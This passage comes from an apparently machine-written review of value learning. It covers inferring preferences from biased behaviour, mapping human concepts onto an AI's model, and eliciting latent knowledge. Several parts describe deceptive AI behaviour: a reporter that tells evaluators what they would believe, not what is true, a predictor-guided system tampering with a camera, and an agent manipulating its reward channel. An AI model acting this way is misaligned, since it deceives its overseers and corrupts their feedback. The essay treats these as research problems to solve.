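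When 50 people saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as agreement with their model, but their margin of error is 7 percentage points, so the result is also consistent with an even split. Another experiment supports the model better. Its 120 participants had already seen evidence that the person liked the café, and they rated temptation as the best explanation both for stopping at the doughnut shop and for taking the detour. Participants without that background, who wrote their own explanations, mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. Those explanations also ranked above temptation in the model.

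This method assumes a short list of possible mistakes and counts discounting as one of them, since it takes a person's real preferences to be the undiscounted totals. Someone who thinks that pleasure today simply matters more than pleasure later would disagree. Evans and colleagues also rely on Armstrong's assumption when they test the model against human judgements, though they call for other standards to replace it.

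### Learning the planner from simulated people

Nobody has a complete list of human biases. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, therefore trained a neural network to act as the planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Its layers imitate the repeated calculation that solves the Bellman equation. The same training method can adjust either the planner or the rewards while the other stays fixed.

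The data came from simulated people moving around random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or a penalty. Some were optimal. Others were naive or sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, looked only a few steps ahead, or were over- or underconfident that their moves would work. Each of these six types also had a version with Boltzmann noise, which made 12 types.

Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This isn't enough, because someone who maximises a reward behaves exactly like someone who minimises its opposite. They tried two further assumptions, with an algorithm for each:

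- **Some rewards are known.** The algorithm trains the planner on 7,000 grids where it has both the rewards and the person's behaviour. It then freezes the planner and searches for the rewards on 1,000 other grids that would make the planner reproduce the behaviour there.
- **The person is close to optimal.** The algorithm first trains the planner to imitate a simulated optimal agent. It uses this planner to make an initial estimate of the rewards on 8,000 grids, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

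To score each method, they planned perfectly with the inferred rewards and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward this earned.

| Method | Average over all 12 types | Optimal person | Optimal person with Boltzmann noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned planner, some rewards known | 89.5% | 86.9% | 91.4% |
| Learned planner, starting from optimal | 86.4% | 88.5% | 91.3% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann noise | 79.7% | 73.9% | 90.7% |
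| Network that assumes an optimal person | 67.0% | 87.3% | 8.5% |
| Exact calculation in place of the network | 71.9% | 98.1% | 8.7% |
| Learned planner, neither further assumption | 2.6% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Learning the planner gained 7 to 10 percentage points over assuming Boltzmann noise. The gain was limited because a neural network is an imprecise planner. For an optimal person, the exact calculation scored about 10 points higher than either learned planner, and Shah and colleagues conclude that this loss is much larger than the benefit of learning. But in their full results, the exact calculation's overall average was well below that of both learned planners, because it failed so badly with some noisy people, although it did best for all six types without noise.

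The task also left little room for improvement. Shah told Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI safety research, that a system mostly needed to find the square with the highest reward. A system can often do that even with the wrong error model.

The last row of the table illustrates the impossibility theorem. Without either further assumption, the algorithm inferred rewards that were worth almost nothing, yet it predicted behaviour best, even on new grids with the same rewards but different walls. A researcher who chose between these methods by their predictions would therefore have picked the one with the worst rewards. On the new grids, this version predicted 72% of an optimal person's moves, while the two successful learned planners predicted 62% and 64%. The exact calculation predicted only 26%, although it had recovered that person's rewards almost perfectly. High accuracy is difficult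 because several moves are often equally good.

The code applies both assumptions more loosely than their wording suggests. "Close to optimal" only describes where training starts, so its influence depends on how long training continues. "Plans in the same way" means that one network handles every grid, which works because neural networks tend to learn fairly simple rules. Shah told Filan that he couldn't define this phrase formally. This second assumption is also a strong one to make about real people, who probably make different mistakes when driving than when saving for retirement.

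Assuming that we know some rewards is more promising, because we sometimes have a good idea what people want. Filan suggested paying participants in lottery tickets. If someone wants to win, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one, so an experimenter would know the reward and could study their mistakes. But this assumes that expected utility is the right way to value a chance, which people dispute in the Allais paradox.

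### When a mistake is informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's preferences are often easier to infer than a perfectly rational person's, if the system has an accurate model of the person's errors. In their example, a driver joins a line of traffic. A driver who plans far enough ahead merges and stays in lane whether they like to go fast or slowly, so their driving doesn't show which they prefer. A short-sighted driver who is happy to go slowly does the same, but one who likes speed reveals that preference by starting to overtake on the right and going off the road.

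In one simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions, so the system began by giving the right one a probability of 25%. After the system watched a driver who planned three steps ahead, this probability rose to a geometric mean of about 50%. With a driver who planned seven steps ahead, it stayed at 25%.

Noise can help for the same reason. If Alice always ate the food she preferred, we could learn from her lunches only which food that was, not how strongly she preferred it. If she is Boltzmann-rational and has no habit, choosing cake 73% of the time means she prefers it by one unit, and 95% means about three units.

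These benefits depend on having the right error model. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased person as merely noisy could lead to worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour. In one case, a short-sighted person walked to a small reward because a much larger one was too far away for them to consider. A system that assumed noise would infer that the larger reward couldn't be much better.

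An error model can be useful without being exact. In many cases, assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength still gave much better results than treating errors as noise. This is encouraging for learning error models, because finding out that someone is short-sighted is easier than measuring how short-sighted they are.

All of this evidence comes from simulated people, whose true rewards the researchers chose. Chan and colleagues point out that an experimenter studying real people would have to infer their rewards from choices or reports that may contain the same biases. Percentages like Shah's therefore can't be calculated for real people without a normative assumption.

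### Choosing the menu

People sometimes reveal a weakness by protecting themselves from it. *Learning Objective Functions from Many Diverse Signals* (Milli, 2022) describes a dieter deciding between two branches of a restaurant chain that differ only in whether they serve dessert. The dieter knows chocolate cake will be hard to resist once they can smell it, so they choose the branch without dessert.

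Milli uses a model of temptation by the economists Gul and Pesendorfer. Each item has a commitment utility *c*, which is how good it is for the person apart from any temptation, and a temptation utility *t*. In the restaurant, the person orders whatever has the highest *c* + *t*. At home, they value a menu *A* at

*U*(*A*) = max (*c* + *t*) − max *t*

where each maximum is over the items on the menu. Suppose salad has *c* = 4 and *t* = 0, and cake has *c* = 0 and *t* = 5. If both are on the menu, the dieter orders cake, and the menu is worth 5 − 5 = 0. A menu with only salad is worth 4. If the cake were less tempting, with *t* = 3, the dieter would order the salad even when both were available. But that menu would be worth only 4 − 3 = 1, because resisting the cake takes effort.

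The dieter's orders reveal only the sum *c* + *t*, which is 4 for salad and 5 for cake. The orders would be the same for someone who wants cake and is tempted by salad, with commitment utilities of 0 for salad and 4 for cake, and temptation utilities of 4 for salad and 1 for cake. Milli proves that every record of orders has an alternative explanation like this that reverses the order of the commitment utilities. Alice's preference and habit could not be separated for the same reason.

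Choices between menus can separate the two explanations. The first person prefers a salad-only menu to a cake-only one, by 4 to 0, and the second prefers the cake-only menu. We don't need to ask about every menu, because a menu's value depends only on the highest *c* + *t* and the highest *t* among its items. Twenty foods can make more than a million menus, but these have at most 400 different values. Milli gives a method for ranking all the menus that *n* items can make. The number of comparisons it needs grows like *n*² log *n* for the full ranking and *n* log *n* for an approximate one.

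The method assumes that people foresee their temptations, since a naive planner would see no reason to avoid the branch with desserts. The method also assumes that the person is right at home and weak in the restaurant. Menu choices are still behaviour, so the impossibility theorem applies to them, and someone could argue that the person has better judgement in the restaurant. Milli's assumption is reasonable for most dieters, smokers and savers, and studies have found that people use commitments to eat better, smoke less and save more. It would be a bad assumption for someone with an eating disorder, whose plans may be far too strict.

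### Testing for bias by intervening

Sometimes an observer can learn about a person's errors only by changing what happens to that person. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) study a user who repeatedly chooses between options and learns from whether each choice succeeds. The observer sees the choices, but not the outcomes or how the user perceived them.

Suppose a user recognises a success only 30% of the time and mistakes a failure for a success 80% of the time. An option that works 90% of the time will seem to work 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 35% of the time. An option that works 10% of the time will seem to work 75% of the time, so the user will come to favour the worse option. A second user perceives outcomes accurately, but their options really do work 35% and 75% of the time. If both users start with the same beliefs and follow the same choice rule,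 they are equally likely to make any given sequence of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that no test based on these choices can tell the users apart better than guessing, however long the record.

They also study confirmation bias, in which users are more likely to see a failure as a success if they already believe in the option. In one simulation of 1,000 rounds, users with this bias had 17 times as much regret as unbiased users. An observer can test for the bias by making an option fail whenever the user chooses it. An unbiased user soon gives up on the option, but a biased user who was already confident in it keeps choosing it. In simulations, the observer could tell the two apart with 95% accuracy after 16 rounds if it also forced the user to keep choosing that option, or after 27 rounds if the user chose freely.

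The proof that observation fails concerns a fixed error of perception, while the proof that intervention works concerns confirmation bias. Nobody has shown whether observation alone could detect confirmation bias, and forced failures don't always expose a fixed error of perception. A user who misses some successes but never mistakes a failure for a success sees every forced failure correctly, so their choices remain indistinguishable from those of a user without the error.

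Biechy and colleagues don't recommend this test for real products. They expect that 16 failures in a row would drive users away, and they want a strict ban on fabricated outcomes. They suggest studies where participants consent, little is at stake, and the evidence against a user's belief is real.

The test also assumes that a choice objectively succeeds or fails. This makes sense for a navigation app, which either gets someone to work on time or doesn't, but less sense for restaurants, where a customer who keeps returning to a place that others dislike may enjoy the food.

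### What language models assume about people

Language models learn from vast amounts of writing about people's motives and mistakes, so they might already contain a usable model of human error. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models available in 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational Than We Really Are*.

In one task, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to predict which of two gambles people would choose, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. People's choices correlated only 0.48 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions correlated 0.94 with that rule and only 0.61 with people's choices. The researchers also asked it to predict the choices of monkeys, and those predictions were less rational and closer to people's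 real choices.

In the other task, inferring preferences, the models ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet instead of two others is stronger evidence than taking it when nothing else is on offer. GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with human participants' ranking, which correlated at 0.98 with a Bayesian model that assumes people choose rationally, with some noise. When electric shocks replaced the sweets, GPT-4o's correlation with human rankings fell to 0.87.

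GPT-4o therefore interpreted choices much as people do, which Armstrong's proposal requires. But Liu and colleagues argue that people also expect one another to be more rational than they are. If so, a system that takes its error model from shared human judgements will tend to mistake people's errors for preferences.

The evidence for this is only suggestive, because Liu and colleagues didn't ask people to predict the same gambles. Their standard of rationality is also a normative assumption, since people who avoid a risky gamble may be doing what they want. The task with the sweets measured only agreement with other people's judgements.

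Later work combines language models with explicit calculations. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a language model proposes what someone's restaurant preferences might be and estimates how likely each move would be under each proposal. The system then uses the person's actual moves to update the probability of each proposal. This could help with unlisted biases, because a language model can suggest explanations that the designer didn't think of. The method still relies on a normative assumption, because the language model's estimates contain one.

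Other researchers build the limits into the planner. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) describes a person's intentions as short computer programs and scores each program by how well a planner with limited computation would reproduce what the person did. *More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some apparently irrational behaviour as the result of limited memory, and *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does something similar for attention. These methods assume that people make mistakes because they lack resources, and that they want whatever they are pursuing within those limits. This is plausible for someone who forgets where they parked, but less so for the dieter, who remembers the diet and orders cake anyway.

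Biechy and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B, a tiny language model by current standards, on their own problem. Given only the record of a user's choices, it did no better than chance at identifying users with a fixed error of perception. When the record included forced failures, its yes-or-no answers about confirmation bias were right at most 68% of the time, although its confidence scores separated the two kinds of user much better. Qwen also showed a similar bias when it played the user, reporting failures as successes up to 35% of the time for options with a good track record. A larger model might well do better with the forced failures, but no model can beat chance on the choices alone, because the two kinds of user produce identical records.

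## In whose concepts should inferred values be expressed?

The methods so far all began with a researcher's list of things the person could care about: cake and fruit for Alice, early and late nights for Ben. A utility function needs a list like this because it assigns numbers to descriptions of outcomes, and the set of descriptions it accepts is its domain. A person and an AI system may describe the same outcome quite differently, so anyone inferring the person's values has to decide which descriptions those values apply to.

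Inferred values could be expressed in terms of sensor readings, which stay the same when theories change. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent, tries to maximise the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) objects that an agent's builders care about its effects on its surroundings. A reward signal is only a proxy for those effects, and the agent may find ways to manipulate it.

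A list of every particle would describe the real world, but not in terms of what people directly care about. As Wentworth (2020) points out in *The Pointers Problem*, people had values long before anyone had heard of quantum fields. They care about things like friends, diamonds and fairness, which they infer from what they see and hear. These things belong to a person's own model of the world, so that model is the natural domain for their values. But people also want the things themselves to go well in the world outside their model. They want their friends to be happy, not just to look happy, and they care about strangers they will never meet.

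### Ignorance that looks like preference

The simplest approach is to express the person's values in the AI system's concepts. Standard IRL does this, since it uses the same states to plan and to explain what the person did. Taylor argued that this approach infers the wrong values when people act on a cruder model of the world than the system's.

Suppose Clara lives in London in 1850, when most doctors blamed cholera on foul air. She can fetch water from a pump whose water tastes clear or from one whose water tastes of iron. Clara divides water into "wholesome" and "bad", judging mostly by taste. She thinks water from the clear pump has a 90% chance of being wholesome, and water from the iron pump 40%. An AI system with modern knowledge divides water by whether it contains cholera bacteria. It estimates that water from the clear pump is free of them 10% of the time, and water from the iron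 pump 99%.

Clara goes to the clear pump on 88% of her trips, which is a log-odds of 2. If *w* is how much she values good water over bad, Boltzmann rationality with σ = 1 gives

(0.90 − 0.40) × *w* = 2 in Clara's concepts, so *w* = 4

(0.10 − 0.99) × *w* = 2 in the system's concepts, so *w* ≈ −2.2

Clara strongly prefers wholesome water in her own concepts, but in the system's concepts she prefers infected water. The modeller could add a separate reward for taste, but if safe water is worth 4 units to Clara, a clear taste must be worth 5.6 to explain her trips, so she would appear to care more about taste than about avoiding cholera.

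Evans and colleagues could infer that someone wrongly believed a restaurant was open. Their method needs a variable the person has a belief about, and Clara has no beliefs about bacteria. A modeller could pretend that she believes the clear pump is 90% free of them, which would explain her trips. But if someone removed the taste of iron from the other pump, her opinion of it would improve even though its bacteria hadn't changed. To predict that change, the error model has to describe how Clara classifies water. Taylor concluded that an error model good enough to fix the problem would have to contain the person's concepts anyway.

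### Inferring the concepts too

Taylor's alternative infers Clara's concepts together with her values. It represents an ontology as a set of states, the probabilities that actions change one state into another, and the probabilities that each state produces particular observations. A history is a sequence of states. The person and the AI system share actions and observations, but the states in the person's ontology, Ω_H, may differ from those in the system's, Ω_AI.

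The system starts with a joint prior over Ω_H, the set of histories described in the person's concepts, and U_H, a utility function that assigns each of those histories a number between 0 and 1. It also assumes an error model, which describes how someone with those concepts and values would act. As it observes the person, the system updates the probability of each combination of Ω_H and U_H. Inferring concepts as well as values adds another source of ambiguity, because people with different concepts can behave identically.

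To use the result with its own predictions, the system needs a map φ from its histories to the person's. For each history ω in Ω_AI, φ gives a probability distribution over the histories in Ω_H that might represent it. The translated utility is the average

U_AI(ω) = E[U_H(φ(ω))]

Let wholesome water be worth 1 to Clara and bad water 0. A sensible φ might count infected water as bad and clear, uninfected water as wholesome. Uninfected water that tastes of iron is a less certain case, so suppose φ gives it a 95% chance of counting as wholesome. The iron pump is then worth 0.99 × 0.95 ≈ 0.94.

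Taylor compared three ways for a system to plan once it has inferred a person's concepts and values. Suppose the system can also filter the clear pump's water through charcoal, an option Clara hasn't thought of. She would give the filtered water a 97% chance of being wholesome, but the system expects it to be free of bacteria only 30% of the time.

| Planning method | Whose predictions | Whose search | Clara's water | True expected utility |
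|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the person | Person's | Person's | Clear pump on 88% of trips | 0.20 |
| Choose the plan the person would expect to turn out best | Person's | System's | Filtered water from the clear pump | 0.30 |
| Maximise U_AI | System's | System's | Iron pump | 0.94 |

The second method is useful when people can recognise a good plan but can't find one. Taylor's example is a logic puzzle whose solution is easy to check but very hard to find. The method is close to acting on predicted approval, and it can't correct mistakes the person would make when judging the plan.

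Only the third method uses everything the system knows, and it depends entirely on φ. Suppose the designers considered bacteria and taste but forgot about lead. The system could sweeten the iron pump's water with sugar of lead, a pleasant-tasting poison. φ would count the sweetened water as certainly wholesome whenever it contained no bacteria, giving it a score of 0.99. This is higher than 0.94, so the system would choose the sweetened water and poison her.

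The map therefore has to be right about more than ordinary water. The system searches for the highest score, and a plan can score highly because it is good or because φ overrates it. The more plans the system considers, the more of these errors it will find. The map also has to cover concepts much vaguer than wholesome water. For instance, if the system manipulates someone in one history, Taylor wanted the map to translate that history into one where the person has little autonomy, but thought it would be imprudent to count on this. Taylor was quite pessimistic about the whole approach because it needs such a powerful and reliable map.

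### Matching two models by their structure

De Blanc had already proposed a way to calculate φ for an agent that replaces its model of the world and has to transfer its goal to the new model. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. The matrix *T*ˣ gives the probability that action *x* leads from one state to another, and the matrix *A* gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. Only the old model has a utility function.

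De Blanc looks for two maps, φ from new states to old ones and φ⁻¹ from old states to new ones. (Despite the notation, φ⁻¹ need not be an exact inverse.) With good maps, either model can simulate the other. To predict the effect of an action in the new model, the agent can translate its state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The maps should therefore make

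φ⁻¹ *T*₀ˣ φ ≈ *T*₁ˣ  and  *A*₀ φ ≈ *A*₁

where 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one. The same should hold in the other direction. De Blanc measures each mismatch by KL divergence, adds them all up, and has a computer search for the maps with the smallest total.

In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it learns that the corridor has five squares. The search often stopped at inferior solutions, but the best of ten runs matched the ends of the two corridors correctly. It matched the new middle square to the two old middle squares with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right-hand end therefore has a utility of 1 in the new model and every other square has 0, which is what most people would expect.

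This goal is easy to translate because the agent can see when it has reached it. If the agent had wanted to be anywhere in the left half of the corridor, the same φ would give the middle square a utility of 0.503. That is a reasonable compromise, but it isn't a real probability, since the agent could know exactly where it was standing and the old concept of "left half" still wouldn't determine whether the middle square counts.

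Clara's concept is harder to match. In her model, wholesome water tastes clear and keeps people well. In the system's model, water from the clear pump usually has only the first property, and water from the iron pump only the second. De Blanc's method would weigh the two mismatches by how much they affect predictions, and would not account for Clara caring more about her health than about taste. He called the method ad hoc and too slow for large models, and suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

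People don't always settle on one way to extend a concept. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an episode of Filan's podcast AXRP, Armstrong observes that the old idea of temperature has split into two: a quantity in physics, the rate at which energy changes with entropy, and how hot or cold something feels. He suggests that a system should notice when features that used to occur together no longer do, then generate several candidate meanings. In his example, a program learns from pictures in which smiling people have "happy" written on them and unsmiling people have "sad". When it finds pictures where the word and the face disagree, it should produce one rule for faces and another for words. Having both rules would show that somebody needs to choose between them, but not which one people meant.

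### Concepts that refer to nothing

Sometimes a better model has no counterpart for the thing a person values. Wentworth asks what an AI system should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts, if there are no ghosts. The person wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, so reassurance wouldn't help, and the system can't make ghosts happier if none exist.

Wentworth makes the problem precise by imagining an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility, where that utility depends mostly on latent variables in the reasoner's own model. The "pointers problem" is to find which features of the world, or of someone else's model, correspond to these variables, and to say what "correspond" means. This looks feasible for some concepts. For example, an alien could discover the pattern we call a tree, because you can learn a lot about other trees by examining one.

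A system that keeps the person's model may make bad predictions, but a better model may have no variables to which the person's values apply. Steinhardt warned that values are sensitive to errors in the AI system's model. Wentworth adds that they are also sensitive to errors in the person's model, which the system's designers can't choose.

Showing people possible futures and asking which they prefer can mislead a system about their values, because they may not notice what matters in each future. In Wentworth's example, the system shows someone pictures from different worlds, in some of which a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. The person ranks a world low if they notice a mass grave in a news photograph, but most of the pictures don't show one, so the system may conclude that they want genocides to stay out of the news. Asking people to rank the system's actions has a similar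 weakness. They can't foresee all the consequences and may lack the concepts to understand the action, just as a premodern thinker would have struggled to rank proposals for genetic engineering.

#### What would count as a good translation

The ghost example confused some readers, because if there are no ghosts then no ghost is unhappy. Demski's follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), instead supposes that someone is honest, works hard and doesn't murder relatives mainly to keep ancestral ghosts happy. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all these values without the old justification. They might drop everything they had justified by ghosts, and be left with pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values the belief had distorted. A good enough model of their behaviour could predict which they would do, but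 they might not trust their own first reaction and might want help thinking it through.

Demski separates this mismatch of concepts from other difficulties discussed under the same name, including identifiability, manipulation and people's limited ability to evaluate options. His more realistic example is depression, which many psychologists think is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. Suppose people could think of depression only as one thing, while an AI system modelled the symptoms in detail but had no variable for depression. We wouldn't want the system to convince people that depression had been cured, or to adopt their cruder model.

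Demski doubts that finding the most faithful translation is the right aim, because even the best available translation might be bad. He proposes that the system tracks depression if, according to the person's own beliefs, its estimates are reliably correlated with how depressed people really are. A correlation with the person's own estimates isn't enough, because the system could achieve that by deceiving them. People already trust experts in this way. Someone might reasonably trust a psychiatrist with a Nobel prize for research on depression more than their own judgement, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. Clara could similarly come to trust a doctor whose patients rarely caught cholera.

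This seems a better standard than structural similarity, since it gives weight to what the person cares about. But it relies on the person's judgement about whom to trust, and people can be wrong about that too.

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, reviewed Wentworth's post and found the question important but not very new, since de Blanc had asked nearly the same one about a single agent. She thought the post's main omission was that people learn. Clara has a prior over many possible models of water rather than one fixed model, and she might give a small probability to the water containing invisible things that make people ill.

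Kosoy sketched a way to define values for such a person. It starts with a coarse model that contains the things the person values. This model allows a range of probabilities where an ordinary model has one, so it leaves open much of how those things behave. Each hypothesis in the person's prior is a more detailed model with its own map back to the coarse one, and a detailed state has the same value as the coarse state it maps to. If "wholesome" is in Clara's coarse model, then the foul-air and bacterial theories are two hypotheses about what makes water wholesome or unwholesome, and her values apply under both.

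Demski argued that a system should use the person's prior as well as their utility function. If a system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't trust that belief, the person has no reason to want plans based on it. He meant the prior that people would endorse on reflection, which may differ from the one they seem to have. Kosoy agreed about using the prior, but noted that if the person already acts almost optimally on it, a system with the same prior can't do much better. She proposed treating the system's computing power as an extra instrument. The system can run programs and learn from the results, which lets it consider hypotheses the person can't. This removes the need for a separate map from one agent's concepts to another's, but only if the coarse model is broad enough to fit every hypothesis that might be true. Kosoy left open what happens when two hypotheses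 predict the same observations but imply different values for the outcome.

### Reporting the truth or reporting what people would believe

Another way to get φ is to train it from examples using machine learning. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions. People choose the sequence whose video looks best. But some sequences would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine.

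The predictor must represent the tampering somehow, or it couldn't forecast the video correctly. The designers therefore train another part, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" using the predictor's internal calculations. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to know the answer. Two very different reporters would pass this training:

- The direct translator works out the answer from what the predictor represents. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the reporter finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
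- The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video, and gives that answer.

The two give the same answers when people can tell what happened, but different answers when the camera footage is misleading. The same would happen with Clara's water. If the training examples were clean spring water and stinking sewage, "safe to drink" and "Clara would think it safe" would fit equally well, but they give opposite answers for the clear water from the pump. Training may even favour the simulator, because the simulator also reproduces the mistakes in the answers people supply.

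Christiano and colleagues tried to rule out the human simulator and found a possible counterexample to each attempt. Designers could penalise complicated reporters, since the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But that model has a fixed size, while translation may become more complicated as the predictor grows, so the penalty could eventually favour the simulator. Designers could also penalise a reporter for relying on the predicted video, which the predictor calculates last. But if a thief first fixes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, the reporter can calculate what people will believe before the predictor has calculated whether the thief takes it. Asking people to learn the predictor's concepts might help, but the most accurate model might not represent diamonds or thieves at all.

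These are worst-case arguments, and the report doesn't estimate how often training would produce a simulator. It says that a dramatic mismatch, such as people thinking in terms of solid objects and the AI system in terms of atoms, is useful as an example but unlikely in practice. Its main concern is a predictor whose messy calculations don't closely match any human concept.

#### Work since 2025

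*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that no training based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback during training is correct. In the paper's example, a system answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. The developers can check its answers about these measurements, but the reports don't record whether the sun was shining, so no feedback can depend directly on the sunshine. An honest system gives its best guess about the sunshine, while another gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept.

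The proof covers systems that perform optimally on their training objective under any change in circumstances. If an honest system and one that simulates the evaluators both do this, training that selects only for performance won't favour either. Like Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, this result is only about behaviour. It doesn't establish which system training usually produces, or what researchers could learn by looking inside the systems.

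Experiments on language models give some reason for optimism about reading a model's internal activity. *Split Personality Training* (2026) cites 2024 experiments by Mallen and Belrose on "quirky" models, in which simple linear probes of that activity recovered correct answers even when the models' outputs were wrong. So a model can represent a fact that it doesn't output, and a fairly simple translation can sometimes recover it. However, the researchers could check the probes against known answers, which is impossible for facts that only the model represents. *Split Personality Training* itself trains a second persona inside the model, rather than an outside decoder, to report what the model represents.

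*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tests whether models' stated beliefs match their other behaviour. The researchers inferred each model's underlying belief about an event from many different responses, then asked it directly for a probability. In the best models, this one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of the inferred belief. Weaker models did significantly worse. This is encouraging because it suggests that capable models usually state the beliefs they act on. But the test measures consistency, so a model would also pass if its answers and its other behaviour were both based on what people would believe.

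*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use the model's knowledge without reading it directly. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of varying quality. When people use the model, they ask it to respond as if to an ideal evaluator. Ideally, the model has learned what separates better evaluators from worse ones and can extend that pattern to an ideal one. But it might instead have learned how the best evaluator in its training would judge, including that evaluator's blind spots. Good performance during training wouldn't show which it had learned.

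### Can the problem of concepts be solved on its own?

Taylor had hoped to divide value learning into separate problems, one about people's mistakes and another about their concepts, but Christiano doubted that this would help. He argued that anyone who solved the easy goal inference problem would have to explain how a person's choices would change if their picture of the world improved. That explanation would also deal with cases like Clara's, but solving the concept problem would not solve the problem of mistakes. He was much more optimistic about Taylor's first two planning methods than about the third, although he thought they would work well only if people could model the world as well as the AI system can. Such people could probably also plan as well as the system, so imitating them would be enough.

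Taylor mostly agreed, but saw two reasons to work on concepts anyway. Solving an easy version of the concept problem would be useful by itself, for example in a system that makes diamonds and has to keep the same goal as it learns new physics. There also seemed to be no promising way to attack the problem of mistakes directly. Christiano accepted the second point, but took it as a reason to avoid any method that depends on solving goal inference, which he thought was probably ill-posed. The alternatives he knew of define everything in terms of human behaviour, so they also avoid the concept problem.

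They also disagreed about how much the easy version would achieve. Taylor wanted models that describe the world at several levels of detail, with diamonds at one level and atoms at another. Christiano replied that facts about his dog follow from physics in principle, but nobody thinks about dogs that way, and much of what people know isn't a summary of anything more detailed. Taylor thought it plausible that a few researchers could produce useful models for diamonds within a few years. But the exchange made Taylor more interested in variations on the second planning method that would use the AI system's predictions without its internal concepts.

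The 2021 report, which Christiano co-wrote, moved partly towards Taylor's position. It treats the mismatch of concepts as a central problem, sets aside errors in people's answers, and considers only plain questions of fact. We can say whether a diamond is in a room without knowing why its owner wants it or what mistakes the owner tends to make, so the two problems seem separable for concrete objects.

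A factual mistake is harder to separate from a difference in meaning for a word like "wholesome". If Clara calls infected water "wholesome", she may be wrong about the water, or she may be correctly using the word to mean that it tastes clean. Choosing between these readings means choosing an error model for her. Clara could probably settle the question herself once she had learned about bacteria. But people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about what "fairness" or "autonomy" covers, and a translator would have to decide which of them is mistaken.

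## Does behaviour reveal a person's ends or only their means?

Most of what people do is a means to something else. Someone drives to the supermarket because they want chocolate, and *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* observes that people usually don't make the trip if they know the chocolate is gone. Chocolate is closer to a terminal goal, something the person wants for its own sake. Getting to the supermarket is an instrumental goal, something they want only for what it leads to. An observer who saw only the drive might mistake getting to the supermarket for the terminal goal.

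Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an AI assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. If the person enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If the person dislikes vegetables but eats them to stay healthy, it should look for a healthier ice cream. In the second case, the choice depends on a belief about what is healthy. An assistant that records the choice as a liking for vegetables builds that belief into its model of the person's preferences, and would keep serving vegetables even if the belief turned out to be false.

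The problem is much smaller when we already know the end or the consequences. Van Roy (2025) points out in *Reward Learning* that the reward in chess is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position, and that players protect their queens only because it helps them win. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports that researchers can recover people's social preferences in fine detail from their choices in economic games. Researchers usually tell players in such games what each choice pays, which leaves less room for mistaken beliefs about the consequences.

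### The reward of a state and its value

Marklund and colleagues call it "conflation" when a learned reward function mixes a state's reward with its value, which also includes the reward the person can expect afterwards. They built a three-state environment to test how much harm a little conflation can do.

In a story that fits their environment, Emma loves the beach but can get there only by spending a day on an uncomfortable coach. Each day at home has a 1 in 15 chance of being followed by a day on the coach. After the coach trip, she spends one day at the beach and is back at home the next day. Her reward is 0 for a day at home, −1 for a day on the coach and 20 for a day at the beach. An AI assistant arranges her travel, and it can also keep her at home or leave her on the coach.

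The best plan is to take every trip and always go on to the beach. Emma then spends 15 days in every 17 at home, one on the coach and one at the beach, for an average reward of (20 − 1)/17 = 1.12 a day. The worst plan is to leave her on the coach forever, for an average of −1 a day.

The value of a state is the extra total reward Emma can expect from starting there instead of at home, if she follows the best plan. Starting on the coach saves her an average wait of 15 days, so its value is 15 × 1.12 = 16.8. Starting at the beach gives her 20 straight away and uses up one day, so its value is 20 − 1.12 = 18.9. The coach has the lowest reward of the three states but nearly the highest value.

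With *r* for reward and *V* for value, a learned reward function with a degree of conflation β is

*r̂* = (1 − β)*r* + β*V*

The definition also allows someone to rescale *r̂* or add a constant to it, since neither changes which plan is best. The last column of the table uses β = 0.2.

| State | Reward | Value | Learned reward with 20% conflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coach | −1 | 16.8 | 2.6 |
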